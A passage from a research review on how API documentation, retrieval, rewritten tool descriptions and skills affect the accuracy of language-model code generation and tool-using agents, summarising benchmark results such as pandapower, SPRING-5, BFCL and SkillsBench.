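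They also tested constrained decoding. A model generates text one token at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. Before each choice, a checker sets the probability of any token that would break the API's specification to zero. The model therefore can't produce an undefined address or argument name, and the number of invented endpoints and arguments fell to zero in every test.

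Average correctness with constrained decoding was 28% for whole calls and 57% for arguments alone, compared with 13% and 26% for the plain prompt. The comparison for whole calls is rough because the averages exclude models that produced no runnable code, and several models produced none until the constraints forced valid syntax. Adding retrieval to the constraints raised correctness for whole calls by a further 43% in relative terms, but lowered it by 14% when the endpoint was already in the prompt. This fits the other results, since a retrieved passage helps a model find the endpoint but also leads it to use too many arguments.

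Even with constraints, over 40% of the arguments-only answers were wrong, because a legal call can still be incorrect. The prototype also cut generation speed from about 30 tokens per second to 7–10, although faster implementations exist. On 28 tasks taken from real GitHub code, models were right 47% of the time with the plain prompt, and retrieval had almost no effect on correctness. Maninger and colleagues attribute the high baseline to common uses of popular APIs, which the models had probably seen in training. The set is small, but the result is consistent with the pattern for familiar libraries.

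### Matching documentation to a model's gaps

Wu, Wang and Fan (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Probing and Demand-Guided Intervention for LLM-Based Power System Code Generation*, measure a model's knowledge in advance instead of judging it from one draft, as selective retrieval does. They tested each model on all 275 documented functions and classes in pandapower, a Python library that simulates electricity grids. The models had to tell real names from invented ones, recall each function's full path and required arguments, answer multiple-choice questions about its purpose, and write a short program that used it. Eight of the nine open models with at least 7 billion parameters scored above 0.90 on the questions about purpose, but none reached 0.50 on writing a working program.

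A ranking program estimates which functions each request needs. The software multiplies that estimate by the model's measured weakness in each layer of documentation, from names and signatures to return values and examples. It then fills a fixed token budget with the snippets that score highest for their length. A minimum score ensures that documentation for clearly needed functions can still be selected even if the model did well on them.

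The test has 2,000 requests for short programs. One request is to change a transformer, disconnect a line, simulate the grid and report the lowest voltage. A program passes if it runs and prints the right number. The table gives average first-attempt pass rates for ten open models.

| Documentation in the prompt | Average prompt tokens | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 182 | 5.8% |
| Function names only | 248 | 9.0% |
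| Pages chosen by BM25 | 4,189 | 11.0% |
| Snippets chosen for the request and the model | 1,451 | 36.7% |
| All layers for the functions the request seems to need | 3,513 | 38.1% |

The chosen snippets beat BM25 by a wide margin while using about a third of the tokens, but the measurements of each model's knowledge contributed little. Replacing the measured weaknesses with the same constant for every function changed average accuracy by at most 1.2 points on the three models tested, and every confidence interval included zero. Most of the benefit seems to come from predicting which functions the request needs. The selector also relies on curated aids, such as rules that link certain phrases to functions and short cards that explain result tables, so its lead over BM25 isn't a measure of the ranking method alone.

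This is consistent with the success of selective retrieval on CloudAPIBench, which worked mainly by keeping wrong pages away from calls the model could already write. The models tested on pandapower could write hardly any of the programs unaided, so there was little existing ability to protect. Even so, providing only function names lowered the score of Llama 3.1 405B, one of the strongest models in the set, from 13.5% to 4.2%.

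### Documentation newer than the model

Documentation for a changed API may contradict what the model remembers, rather than fill a gap in its memory as documentation for a rare API does. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this conflict using 270 updates to eight Python libraries, all from after December 2023, and 11 models with training data from before that date. In 45 of the updates, the library deprecated or removed a function and recommended another. Another 128 updates modified a function, and 97 added one.

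Each model had to write a short program that used the updated function. The prompt contained a brief note about the change, either alone or with the full documentation. GPT-5 mini judged whether each program had adopted the update at least in part. On a sample, its judgments matched those of human judges 91% of the time. The researchers then ran the programs that had adopted the update, using the right version of the library.

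With only the note, 74.64% of programs adopted the update, and 42.55% of those ran. With full documentation, 92.87% adopted it, and 66.36% of those ran. The improvement across all programs is larger than either increase alone. Multiplying the averages, the share of all programs that both adopted the update and ran rose from roughly 32% to 62%.

The researchers also asked the models to reason before writing, then to check their code against the documentation and rewrite it if necessary. Reasoning alone raised the share of executable code only to about 68%, and the self-check brought it to 74%. The table shows this share for each type of update, averaged over the models.

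| Type of update | Note only | Note and documentation | With reasoning and self-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deprecated or removed function | 45.7% | 77.2% | 78.9% |
| Modified function | 44.4% | 58.2% | 67.9% |
| New function | 37.5% | 63.7% | 74.8% |

Replacing a deprecated function is relatively easy, since the recommended replacement is often one the model can already use. Modified functions are harder because the name stays the same while the arguments change, so the usage the model learned earlier still seems correct. For modified functions, documentation even lowered the executable share of some models. GPT-4o mini fell from 78% to 70%, and CodeLlama-13B from 42% to 14%, although the self-check later raised CodeLlama-13B to 64%.

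Ashik and colleagues classified the failures that remained after the self-check. In 195 programs, the model had not adopted the update. Of these, 42.1% left it out, 16.4% used the old API and 12.3% mixed old and new. GPT-4o mini, for example, had the documentation for NumPy's new `unique_values` function but called the older `unique`. Among failures to adopt a new function, 63% involved an invented one. Another 781 programs adopted the update and then crashed. Wrong parameters caused 26.6% of these crashes, and false assumptions about the function's behaviour, such as calling a method that the returned object doesn't have, caused 16%. But 47.9% were unrelated to the update. Much of the remaining shortfall therefore reflects weak programming by small models rather than a conflict with their memory. The test would also miss any program that runs but gives a wrong result.

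Results from Liu and colleagues suggest that a page on a modified function should include the function's signature. They gave Qwen2.5-Coder-7B usage examples with or without the signature. For new functions, adding the signature barely changed the success rate, from 68.5% to 69.1%. For functions whose signature had changed, it raised the rate from 61.2% to 71.4%. An example shows one valid call but may not show which old arguments no longer work.

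Earlier benchmarks had shown that models struggle to write code for a particular version of a library. According to Ashik and colleagues, the best models on GitChameleon 2.0, a benchmark of version-specific Python tasks, succeed only 48% to 51% of the time. On VersiCode, a similar benchmark, models often fail to follow instructions about the version. Ashik and colleagues also cite a study in which models used deprecated APIs in 25% to 38% of cases across eight Python libraries.

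Two newer benchmarks show that the problem persists in stronger models. In *LibEvoBench*, Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) removed calls to PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy from real code and asked models to restore them. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5 to 10 points lower on APIs that had changed between versions than on stable ones. Describing the missing function without naming it raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points for most models. Adding the library's version number to the description made no measurable difference. In most errors, the model chose a real function from the right library that did not fit the task. The models worked without extended reasoning, so these scores may understate what they can do.

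Recent training does not fully solve the problem either, because a model can have seen every version of a library and still confuse them. *Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions* (2026) tests models on successive versions of Qiskit, a library for programming quantum computers. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.669 and GPT-5.3-codex scored 0.601. Among models trained on data from after version 2.0's release, only Grok 4.20 scored above 0.50 on the older version 1.3.

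Neither benchmark repeats the comparison on the 270 updates, where a correct new page contradicts a model's outdated memory. Strong current models would probably do better than the 66% average, since GPT-4o mini, the best of the 11, already reached 77% with documentation, but how much better has not been measured. For now, the result supports adding a signature and a self-check when an API has changed, but it is a poor estimate of how often a current agent would ignore a correct page.

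### From one call to a long task

A model may write a call correctly on its own and get it wrong inside a larger program. Wu and colleagues saw this when they tested their method on OpenDSS, another grid simulator. In isolated questions, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B recalled 72 of 76 access paths correctly, so the selector left out most of the documentation on names and signatures. But 17 of 18 programs that controlled grid devices failed because they used names that don't exist, such as `Tap` instead of `TapNumber`. With pages chosen by embedding similarity, only six failed this way. The researchers then gave priority to the names and signatures of all the functions a request needed. All 18 programs ran, and accuracy on the full set of 90 OpenDSS tasks rose from 16% to 41%, still below the 67% reached with the larger set of retrieved pages.

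Single-call tests also don't measure how well an agent recovers from errors. In the pandapower experiment, models could see their error messages and revise their programs up to three times. This raised average accuracy from 37% to 45% when they started with the chosen snippets, but only from 6% to 12% when they started without documentation. Retries and documentation therefore can't replace each other, at least for an unfamiliar library. An error message may show that a function doesn't exist without naming the right one.

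Retries can't fix a silent failure because nothing prompts the agent to try again. Wu and colleagues estimate that nearly one in five programs that produced the right number did the wrong analysis, for example by omitting a requested change to the grid. In a longer task, later steps might build on that faulty simulation.

The chosen snippets added an average of 1,269 tokens to a single prompt. If they stayed in the prompt for a 40-turn task, the model would process about 51,000 extra input tokens, before any reduction from caching. The prompt would also contain a growing record of calls and results, whereas in most single-call tests it contains little besides the documentation and the request.

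Finally, a single-call test leaves out most of the work of deciding what to do. In the pandapower set, some requests name the line to reinforce, while others ask for "the most heavily loaded line", which the program must find first. Every model still did worse on the second kind with the chosen snippets in the prompt. The documentation explained how to call the simulator, but the model had to work out which line the engineer meant.

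## Experiments that change what the documentation says

The most direct way to measure how documentation affects an agent is to change only the documentation and keep the agent and its tasks fixed. Some researchers remove information from good documentation and measure how much performance drops, while others rewrite poor documentation and measure how much performance improves. In most of these experiments, the agent works through a whole task and can make several calls and retry, so it has a chance to make up for gaps in the documentation.

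### Removing descriptions

In *More Vulnerable than You Think*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed tool descriptions, parameter descriptions, or both from the documentation for 212 ToolBench tasks, but kept the tool and parameter names. ToolBench is the benchmark of real web services that came with *ToolLLM*, and GPT-4 wrote the complete documentation they started from. Nine models attempted the tasks with each version of the documentation, and the table gives the percentage they completed.

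| Documentation | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama 3.1 8B | Average of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 64.9 | 62.0 | 51.4 | 60.0 |
| No tool descriptions | 62.8 | 57.8 | 52.9 | 58.0 |
| No parameter descriptions | 63.1 | 54.9 | 48.7 | 56.1 |
| Neither | 62.4 | 56.9 | 45.6 | 55.1 |

Removing both the tool and parameter descriptions hurt all nine models, but the average loss was only five points. Removing only the parameter descriptions did more damage than removing only the tool descriptions for every model except GPT-4o. An agent can often guess a tool's purpose from its name and parameters, but it is harder to guess what value a parameter should have. A few scores rose without the descriptions. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, scored 1.5 points higher without the tool descriptions, but that is a difference of only about three tasks.

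The small loss may also reflect the scoring. In ToolBench, a language model judges whether the agent completed the task, and it might accept a wrong value that the agent reports with confidence.

### Changing one field at a time

Lu and colleagues made finer changes, using the 17 kinds of information, or fields, they had found in tool documentation. They tested these changes on WorkBench, a simulated office with 26 tools for email, calendars and similar work. They removed a field if a tool's documentation contained it, and otherwise wrote it from the tool's code and the benchmark's correct results, keeping everything else the same. A single change raised or lowered the success rate by 6.34 points on average.

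With GPT-4o as the agent, six documentation fields had effects in the same direction across all three task areas the paper compares. For example, adding constraints on when and how to call a tool raised success by 0.75 to 11.25 points, and removing the label for a tool's task area lowered it by 3.75 to 13.75 points. The effects of other fields varied by task area. Marking which parameters are required raised success by 2.5 points in data analysis but lowered it by 5.6 points in email.

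Lu and colleagues then compared GPT-4o, GLM-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on data analysis and found that 12 of the 17 fields helped some models and hurt others. For example, removing the marks for optional parameters hurt GPT-4o and GLM-5 but helped Claude Haiku 4.5 by 7.5 points. They conclude that no fixed format suits every agent.

That may be true, but this count is weak evidence for it. If no field had any effect and each measured change was up or down at random, three models would agree on the direction one time in four, so about 13 of the 17 fields would change direction between models by chance alone. Lu and colleagues describe repeated runs for their later experiments but not for this one. The largest shifts are harder to dismiss as chance, and the consistent benefit of stating constraints agrees with the results for argument lists on single calls.

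### One missing rule

A single sentence of documentation can matter more than an average over fields suggests. *SPRING-5* (Huang, 2026) gives an example from tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. An agent for a simulated shop has a tool that looks up orders, and the tool's description includes a warning that order numbers begin with a "#". With this description, the agent solved its tasks in the fewest possible calls. When Huang deleted only the warning and its example, the agent used 17.4 times as many calls.

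Huang measures cost with an index:

```
cost index = calls charged / calls an ideal solver needs
```

A run that ends with the right answer is scored by the number of calls it made. A run that ends with a wrong answer, or none, is scored as 25 calls, the maximum allowed. If each order lookup ideally takes one call, and every successful run takes just one, an index of 17.4 means that about two thirds of the runs failed. A customer may well leave out the "#", and the agent no longer had a reason to add it.

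Huang tested seven tools from the same shop, and the agent reached the ideal on all of them with the original text. When Huang deleted the maintainers' clarifications, the agent fell short on only one tool, the order lookup. This model didn't need the clarifications for the other six.

The SPRING-5 benchmark consists of 20 tools for which Huang deliberately planted such a gap. Each tool has a defective description with one fault, an honest description that states the rule, and a set of tasks (344 in all) with known answers. Huang chose rules that a competent engineer would not guess, and preferred faults that lead to a plausible wrong number over faults that cause an error. Most of the runs used gpt-5.6-luna, and some used gpt-5.6-sol, a stronger model from the same family. The cost index for gpt-5.6-luna was about 13 with the defective descriptions and about 1.2 with the honest ones.

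This index mainly counts wrong answers, as Huang acknowledges, because the 25-call penalty makes up more than 90% of the total for the defective text. The difference in effort on solved tasks is much smaller. On 60 tasks that the agent could solve with any of the repaired texts in a later comparison, it made 1.43 calls per correct answer with the defective text and 1.02 with the honest one.

With the defective text, gpt-5.6-luna gave a wrong answer in 1,597 of 2,644 runs. Of those wrong answers, 857 (54%) were silent, meaning the record showed no sign of the error. Silent wrong answers made up about a third of these runs. For the stronger model, half of the wrong answers were silent.

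It was hard to predict which faults would fail silently. Huang expected 13 of the 20 to do so, but only seven of those 13 did in most cases, along with four of the other seven. A developer reading a description may therefore misjudge whether its gaps would cause an error rather than a silent failure.

A stronger model can fill some gaps in the documentation. On four of the 20 tools, gpt-5.6-sol came close to the ideal cost with the defective text, while gpt-5.6-luna's index on the same tools was between 4.0 and 18.3. On the other 16, the missing rule still raised both models' costs. SPRING-5 shows how much an unguessable rule can matter, but the size of the effect depends on Huang's choice of faults and is weak evidence about an average tool.

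### Rewriting from the existing text

If one missing sentence can do so much harm, an obvious remedy is to have a language model improve the documentation. The earliest methods worked mainly from the existing text. In *EASYTOOL* (Yuan, Song and colleagues, 2024), ChatGPT first condenses a tool's documentation to a short account of its purpose and functions, then writes a sample situation for each function with suitable parameter values. This cut the average length of the documentation in ToolBench from 2,530 to 748 tokens, and in RestBench, a smaller benchmark built on film and music services, from 3,881 to 103.

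With the models of the time, success also rose, but later comparisons are less favourable. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use*, ran EASYTOOL with GPT-4.1 on RestBench and on StableToolBench, a more stable version of ToolBench. Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Tool Probing*, ran it with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the multi-turn tasks of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a public benchmark of tool calls.

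| Test | Agent's model | Unit scored | Original text | EASYTOOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench, hardest tasks (Yuan and colleagues) | GPT-4 | Tasks | 46.0% | 70.0% |
| StableToolBench, one single-step set (Guo and colleagues) | GPT-4.1 | Steps | 73.0% | 67.4% |
| StableToolBench, one multi-step set (Guo and colleagues) | GPT-4.1 | Steps | 50.7% | 41.4% |
| RestBench, films (Guo and colleagues) | GPT-4.1 | Tasks | 49.5% | 52.5% |
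| RestBench, music (Guo and colleagues) | GPT-4.1 | Tasks | 34.9% | 43.2% |
| BFCL, multi-turn (Mao and colleagues) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Tasks | 41.8% | 48.4% |

On StableToolBench, the agent did better with the original documentation than with the condensed version. Guo and colleagues attribute this to prompts that Yuan and colleagues tuned for older models. They say their result agrees with *PLAY2PROMPT* (2025), which describes a method for refining documentation by trying out the tool. The gain with DeepSeek-V4-Flash does not fit their explanation well, because that model is also recent. Lu and colleagues offer another explanation, that EASYTOOL's fixed template can remove a field that a particular agent needs. Both causes could contribute, and condensing documentation is evidently risky when nobody checks the result.

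Guo and colleagues' method, Trace-Free+, also works from the existing text for a new tool, but its training draws on an agent's use of other tools. They ran an agent on invented requests for 991 tools and recorded its successes and failures. A language model then used these records to write improved descriptions, and they trained a small model with 4 billion parameters to produce the same descriptions. Most examples early in training included a summary of what had gone wrong, while most later examples contained only the original description and the schema, the only inputs the model receives in use.

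The small model is meant to learn what agents tend to need, such as when not to use a tool, which values a parameter accepts and which other tool supplies an identifier. One example in the paper is a tool that finds the year in which a scientific work appeared. An agent asked about Newton's law of gravitation passes "Law of Universal Gravitation" as the title. If the tool's description requires the full title, the agent passes *Philosophiæ Naturalis Principia Mathematica* and gets the right year.

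On multi-step tasks in StableToolBench, GPT-4.1 got every step right in 33.5% of tasks with the original tool descriptions and 44.6% with Trace-Free+. On RestBench, the rate rose from 49.5% to 74.9% for film tasks and from 34.9% to 49.3% for music tasks. On single-step tasks, Trace-Free+ did no better than having a model apply general writing guidelines to each description (60.7% against 61.6%). All these figures somewhat overstate the agent's reliability, because the test called the correct tool after each step even if the agent had chosen another, so a mistake could not affect later steps.

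Rewriting the descriptions also helped more than training the agent, at least on unfamiliar tools. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen agent on the first set of tools and tested it on RestBench. Training alone raised its success rate from 54.1% to 55.0%, the rewritten descriptions alone raised it to 62.1%, and both together raised it to 62.9%. On BFCL's single calls, where strong models already do well, the gains were small, with the largest being 2.4 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

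A rewriter without access to the tool has to guess. One original description, for a service that rates how walkable an address is, listed the options for a `format` parameter as movie, series and episode, evidently copied from an unrelated film service. Trace-Free+ replaced them with JSON or an empty value, and added that two other parameters accept only the character "1". Guo and colleagues present these inferences as correct but concede that the model may invent limits for unfamiliar tools. They have not measured how often it does.

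This could make matters worse for the parcel carrier. The schema specifies only that the dispatch date is text. A rewriter might well add, based on many other tools, that the year comes first, and an agent would then have a written instruction to use the wrong format.

### Rewriting from experience with the tool

A method has to observe the tool to learn a rule that is missing from its documentation. DRAFT, introduced in *From Exploration to Mastery* (Qu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), does this by trial and error. A language model invents a request for the tool, chooses parameter values and makes the call. A model given a second prompt compares the result with the documentation and suggests changes. With a third prompt, a model rewrites the text and proposes what to try next. If a new request is too similar to an earlier one, the software discards it and asks for another. The process stops when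 two successive versions of the documentation are nearly the same.

DRAFT can find a parameter value that causes an error. It is less likely to detect that a valid result doesn't mean what it seems to, because it has no correct answer to compare it with. Lu and colleagues also object that trying out tools one at a time does not reveal the mistakes an agent makes in the middle of a real task.

Their own method, DOCSCHISEL, therefore starts from an agent's failures on complete tasks with known answers. For each tool, it goes through these steps:

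1. The agent attempts a set of tasks that require the tool, and the software keeps the failed runs.
2. A language model compares each failed run with the correct one and names the fields of the documentation that may be responsible.
3. The model plans which fields to add, remove or refine, and merges the plans from different failures.
4. The model applies the plan to the original documentation. Starting from the original each time keeps errors from accumulating over several rewrites.
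5. The agent tries again with the new text. The text remains a candidate only if the agent does at least as well as with the original on a separate set of validation tasks.

The software repeats this five times by default and keeps the best candidate, or the shortest if several tie for best. It also applies lessons from one tool to others in the same task area.

Lu and colleagues tested the repaired documentation on 829 new tasks for the same tools. Success rose on average by 95.89% compared with the original documentation and by 75.15% compared with EASYTOOL and DRAFT. These are relative gains, which look large when the starting point is low. A rise from 5% to 15%, for example, would count as a gain of 200%. In data analysis, the GPT-4o agent succeeded on 56% of tasks when Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the repairs, but on only 21% when GPT-4o wrote them.

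The repaired documentation was about a quarter longer than the original, at 189 tokens per tool, so it adds little overhead at run time. The repair took 12.65 minutes per tool because the agent had to redo its tasks after every rewrite. For most developers, collecting tasks with known answers would be the greater burden.

### Five repair methods on the same faults

Huang compared five ways of repairing the defective descriptions in SPRING-5. Each method could change the wording but could not add or rename parameters. The main score is the share of the gap between the defective text and the ideal that the repair closes:

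```
gap closed = (index before − index after) / (index before − 1)
```

For example, a repair that lowers the index from 13.4 to 9.2 closes about a third of the gap. The table shows the results for gpt-5.6-luna.

| Method | What the writer sees | Gap closed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASYTOOL | The existing definition | 1.0% | −10.3% to 12.3% |
| DRAFT | Results of its own trial calls | 10.4% | −1.4% to 25.6% |
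| Online loop | One agent run at a time | 12.9% | −2.8% to 32.6% |
| Batch rewrite | All training runs at once | 32.9% | 14.4% to 55.0% |
| Batch rewrite with labels | All training runs, marked right or wrong | 58.2% | 35.2% to 79.5% |

EASYTOOL's result is expected, since a summary of a definition cannot include a rule that the definition omits. For the first three methods, the interval includes zero. Huang reimplemented EASYTOOL and DRAFT for this test, so the scores reflect their approach and may not match those of the original software.

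DRAFT also did worse than the unrepaired text in one comparison of calls per correct answer. Huang counted these calls on the tasks that the agent solved with every method, and DRAFT closed 14% of the gap. Leaving out the online loop added four tasks to that set, and on the larger set the agent made more calls with DRAFT's text than with the unrepaired text. The measure is unstable at this sample size, since four tasks were enough to reverse the result.

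The batch rewrite did better than the online loop mainly because its writer read more runs, 172 compared with about 24 for the loop's writer. Comparing many runs can reveal a pattern that no single run contains. When Huang limited the batch rewrite to one run per tool, it closed 14% of the gap, close to the loop's 11% in the same experiment. It closed 25% with three runs per tool and 34% with all the runs.

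Knowing which runs were wrong helped even more, which is expected when half of the wrong answers look like right ones. Huang treats the labelled version as an upper limit because a deployed system rarely has known answers to check against. DOCSCHISEL also relies on known answers, so its large gains should be compared with the last row of the table.

Checking a rewrite before using it can also make the result less effective. In one variant, Huang held back 30% of the training tasks to test each new text against the old one. This variant closed 8.5 points less of the gap than the plain batch rewrite, because the writer had fewer runs to learn from.

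### How often identical texts look different

Huang's most useful test for readers of this literature compared separate sets of runs that used the same defective text. The ratio between their costs on any one tool should therefore have been close to 1, but for gpt-5.6-luna, 95% of the ratios fell between 0.64 and 1.56.

If a new text counts as better when it cuts a tool's cost by at least 10%, then 11.9% of the comparisons between identical texts would have shown an improvement. If a 5% rise counts as harm, another 19% would have shown harm. Averaging over 20 tools helps, but not enough to distinguish similar methods. Huang estimates that a test of this size would detect a true difference of 0.20 in the cost ratio only 54% of the time, and that detecting it 80% of the time would require about 39 tools.

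Replacing defective text with accurate text has an effect far larger than this noise. The differences that rank the first three methods in the table are not much larger than the noise, and neither are many of the small improvements that papers on documentation report from single runs.

Huang also tried the online loop on 323 single-call requests from BFCL, using the original documentation rather than a deliberately damaged version. Accuracy rose 3.4 points from 59.1%, with an interval from −0.4 to 7.4. One reason for the weak result is that gpt-5.6-sol could already answer 62% of the requests from the original text, and the smaller model got 94.5% of those right, so better wording could add almost nothing on them.

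A version of the loop that reviewed every run raised the smaller model's accuracy on a group of 98 harder requests from 2% to 8%. Of the 121 requests that neither model could answer, 50 involved a description that contradicted its own schema. For example, the description of a music search instructs the caller to pass "dontcare" to include songs from any year, but the `year` parameter accepts only integers. The models invented a year or sent 0. Omitting the parameter would have worked, but the description doesn't mention that option.

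In another 20 cases, the models supplied an optional argument that the request did not call for, much as they did with Asana's debugging option in the tests of web APIs. Huang judges that better descriptions could fix 72 of the 121 failures. The rest had other causes, such as a request that gave a date without a year.

### Other tools in the prompt

In most of Huang's runs the agent had a single tool, but a working agent may have dozens, so Huang repeated the experiment with the defective tool alone, with four others and with nine others. The cost index for the defective text stayed between 13.3 and 13.8. The honest text closed at least 97% of the gap at every size, and the online loop closed between 6% and 19%, with no clear trend. A missing rule does about as much harm in a catalogue of ten tools as alone, at least when the tools are as different from one another as Huang made them.

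The exception was a pair of similar tools, one that searches a regional index of documents and one that concerns a user's permissions. A rewrite of the first tool's description added, correctly, that the user must have permission for the region. With this text in the prompt, the agent sometimes called the permissions tool instead. This was rare (11 of 388 calls in the worst case), but the agent never called a wrong tool in 2,064 runs with the defective or honest texts. Similarly, on BFCL, rewriting one description lowered the share of requests that reached the right function from 100% to 87.5% for one group.

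So an accurate repair to a tool's description can still do harm, because the agent reads that description alongside all the others. Testing the new description only on the tool it describes will not reveal this harm.

Guo and colleagues got a more encouraging result with much larger catalogues. They gave GPT-4.1 up to 150 additional tools on the multi-step tasks of StableToolBench, and this time did not correct its wrong choices. Averaged over the catalogue sizes, the agent's success was 61% higher in relative terms with Trace-Free+ descriptions than with the original ones. About 90% of the added tools were random ones from other categories, so similar tools were again uncommon. But Trace-Free+ descriptions include when not to use a tool, which may help the agent distinguish similar tools.

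### Recording what tools return

A writer who revises documentation may misread the evidence. Mao and colleagues avoid this by showing the agent the evidence itself. They note that documentation usually explains how to call a tool but seldom shows what the tool returns, although the next call often depends on it. In their example, a file service has two functions, `open(path)` and `read(handle)`. An agent that has never seen a handle may pass the file's name to `read`, fail, and make the same mistake in the next task.

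In Lightweight Tool Probing, the model explores the tools once, before any task, in an isolated copy of the environment. It runs 80 short sessions in the BFCL test, and the software stores each call with its response. During a task, a retriever adds at most three successful responses to the prompt at each step, limited to 1,800 characters. The prompt also includes a note that the values come from the test environment, so the agent still has to get its own file handles and booking numbers. The method needs no correct answers and no training.

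On BFCL's 800 multi-turn tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 41.75% to 49.75% while using 9% more tokens, including those for the exploration. EASYTOOL scored 48.4%, which is not statistically distinguishable from 49.75%, but it used twice as many tokens as the plain agent. Mao and colleagues then built a new set of records and ran three paired repeats, which gave an average gain of 6.3 points (95% interval 4.2 to 8.4). Two models that started above 54% gained less, with GLM-5.3 improving by 4.5 points and Qwen3.5-397B by 1.6.

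Mao and colleagues also ran controls in which they cut several versions of the added text to the same length at every step. The recorded responses scored 3.6 points higher than the same calls without their responses (interval 1.4 to 6.0). Neither the calls alone nor records from other tools gave a clear improvement over adding nothing. The benefit therefore came from relevant content, not from a longer prompt.

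Careful summaries and usage instructions that a model wrote from the records worked as well as the raw records, though writing them took an extra pass over the material. Coverage mattered more than format. With half as many sessions, the agent reached 41% if they covered all eight groups of tools and 38% if they covered only four. Giving the agent five records at each step was no better than giving it three.

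Even relevant records can cause failures. In the main BFCL run, they turned 121 failures into successes and 58 successes into failures. The harm outweighed the benefit for most models already trained to use the tools. Mao and colleagues trained four smaller models on successful runs that DeepSeek-V4-Flash had made with the records, and all four did better than models trained on its ordinary runs. But when they added records to the trained models' prompts, three of the four lost between 3 and 5 points. With the records, one of those three, Qwen3.5-9B, completed 22 tasks it had failed without them, but failed 34 it had completed. In one of those 34, it kept reading an empty file and never reached the next step.

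## Agent benchmarks with and without skills, by task difficulty

On BFCL, records of earlier tool calls helped an agent that was new to the tools and hurt most of the agents that had already trained on those tools. If that pattern is general, injected text should help more on tasks an agent finds hard than on tasks it finds easy. Skills are the best way to test this, because several benchmarks run agents on the same whole tasks with and without them. But even the average effect varies across these benchmarks. Skills raised scores by about 17 points on one, barely changed them on another, and slightly lowered them for every model on a third.

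### SkillsBench

In the February 2026 version of SkillsBench, Li and colleagues tested seven combinations of model and harness on 84 tasks from 11 fields. Skills raised the average pass rate from 24.3% to 40.6%, a gain of 16.2 points before rounding. All seven combinations improved, but the gain varied widely between fields.

| Field | Without skills | With skills | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
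| Healthcare | 34.2% | 86.1% | +51.9 |
| Manufacturing | 1.0% | 42.9% | +41.9 |
| Finance | 12.5% | 27.6% | +15.1 |
| Mathematics | 41.3% | 47.3% | +6.0 |
| Software engineering | 34.4% | 38.9% | +4.5 |

Agents failed about as often in healthcare as in software engineering, yet skills helped more than ten times as much in healthcare. An agent's failure rate is therefore a poor guide to how much a skill will help. Li and colleagues suggest that models see a lot of programming in training but little about procedures such as harmonising clinical data, so a software skill is more likely to repeat what the model already knows. The fields average fewer than eight tasks each, so a few unusual tasks could account for some of the differences between fields.

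Skills lowered the pass rate on 16 of the 84 tasks, including one on merging taxonomies, where it fell by 39.3 points. The longest, most comprehensive skills were associated with an average loss of 2.9 points, and shorter but detailed ones with an average gain of 18.8. Few runs used comprehensive skills, and those runs covered different tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. The pattern is similar in the current version, where the five tasks with the longest skills gained 0.7 points on average and the other length groups gained between 14.5 and 21.5.

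Guidance that models wrote themselves just before a task lowered the pass rate by 1.3 points on average. Li and colleagues later tried a stricter procedure, in which one session writes the skills and a new session solves the task. Three agents scored 8 to 12 points lower under this procedure than with no skills, partly because the second session often did not open the skills.

In an O'Reilly article, an engineer objects that a new agent in this kind of test writes a skill and uses it immediately, with no experience to put into it, which is similar to asking the model to think harder. The engineer got much better results with skills drawn from real debugging sessions.

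### Version 1.1 and newer models

Li and colleagues ran the 87 tasks in SkillsBench version 1.1 with 18 combinations of model and harness. The average pass rate rose from 33.9% without skills to 50.5% with them, a gain of 16.6 points. This is almost the same gain as in February, though the task set has changed. According to *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), version 1.1 shares 79 tasks with an earlier set of 86, and some of the shared tasks have new instructions, skills or environments.

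BenchFlow's project page, *SkillsBench v1.1*, lists results for 24 combinations as of 16 June 2026. Its stated design goal is for the best agents to score below 50%, but GPT-5.5 in the OpenHands harness scored 51.5% without skills and 67.3% with them.

The testing company Vals AI has since run the benchmark on newer models. In its update of 19 November 2026, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the best score with skills, 69.8%. Skills raised the scores of the ten models in its paired comparison by 17.6 to 25.4 points. Grok 4.6 had the smallest gain and reached 55.8%. Searching for tools no longer helps the newest models choose them more accurately, but skills still improve their results on these tasks.

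The weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, gained the least, rising from 16.0% to 20.1%, while GLM 5.1, a mid-range model, rose from 32.7% to 58.4%. Part of the reason is that agents in SkillsBench choose whether to open a skill, and Flash Lite opened one in only 46% of its runs. The harness also matters. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened a skill in 90% of runs in Google's own harness and gained 24.8 points, but in OpenHands it opened one in 54% of runs and gained 19.0 points.

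Skills can also save money. With Claude Opus 4.7 in OpenHands, the average attempt cost $10.99 without skills and $6.37 with them. The cost per correct task fell from about $26 to $12. In Claude Code, skills made the same model's attempts more expensive, but the cost per correct task still fell, from about $12 to $11.

### Hard tasks in SkillsBench

SkillsBench sorts its tasks into three tiers by how long a typical specialist would need to complete them without AI. In version 1.1, 6 tasks take under an hour, 53 take one to four hours, and 28 take more than four. Li and colleagues report no pass rates by tier for either version, so their results do not directly show whether skills help more on longer tasks.

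As a rough check, the list of the ten tasks with the largest gains shows no sign that gains depend on human working time. None of the six shortest tasks is on the list, but ten tasks drawn at random would miss all six nearly half the time. At least five of the ten are in the middle tier and at least two are in the longest, which is about what one would expect from the tier sizes.

The agents' own pass rates show a clearer pattern. All ten tasks had pass rates between 0% and 11% without skills, and gained an average of 67 percentage points with them. In one task, the agent has to analyse hedge funds' filings with the US financial regulator. No agent passed without a skill, but 68.5% of runs passed with one that documents the regulator's API and the structure of the filings. In another, the agent has to identify river stations at risk of flooding. The pass rate rose from 1.9% to 68.5% with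 a skill that names the statistical distribution the US Geological Survey uses. In both cases, the agents seem to have lacked a few specific facts.

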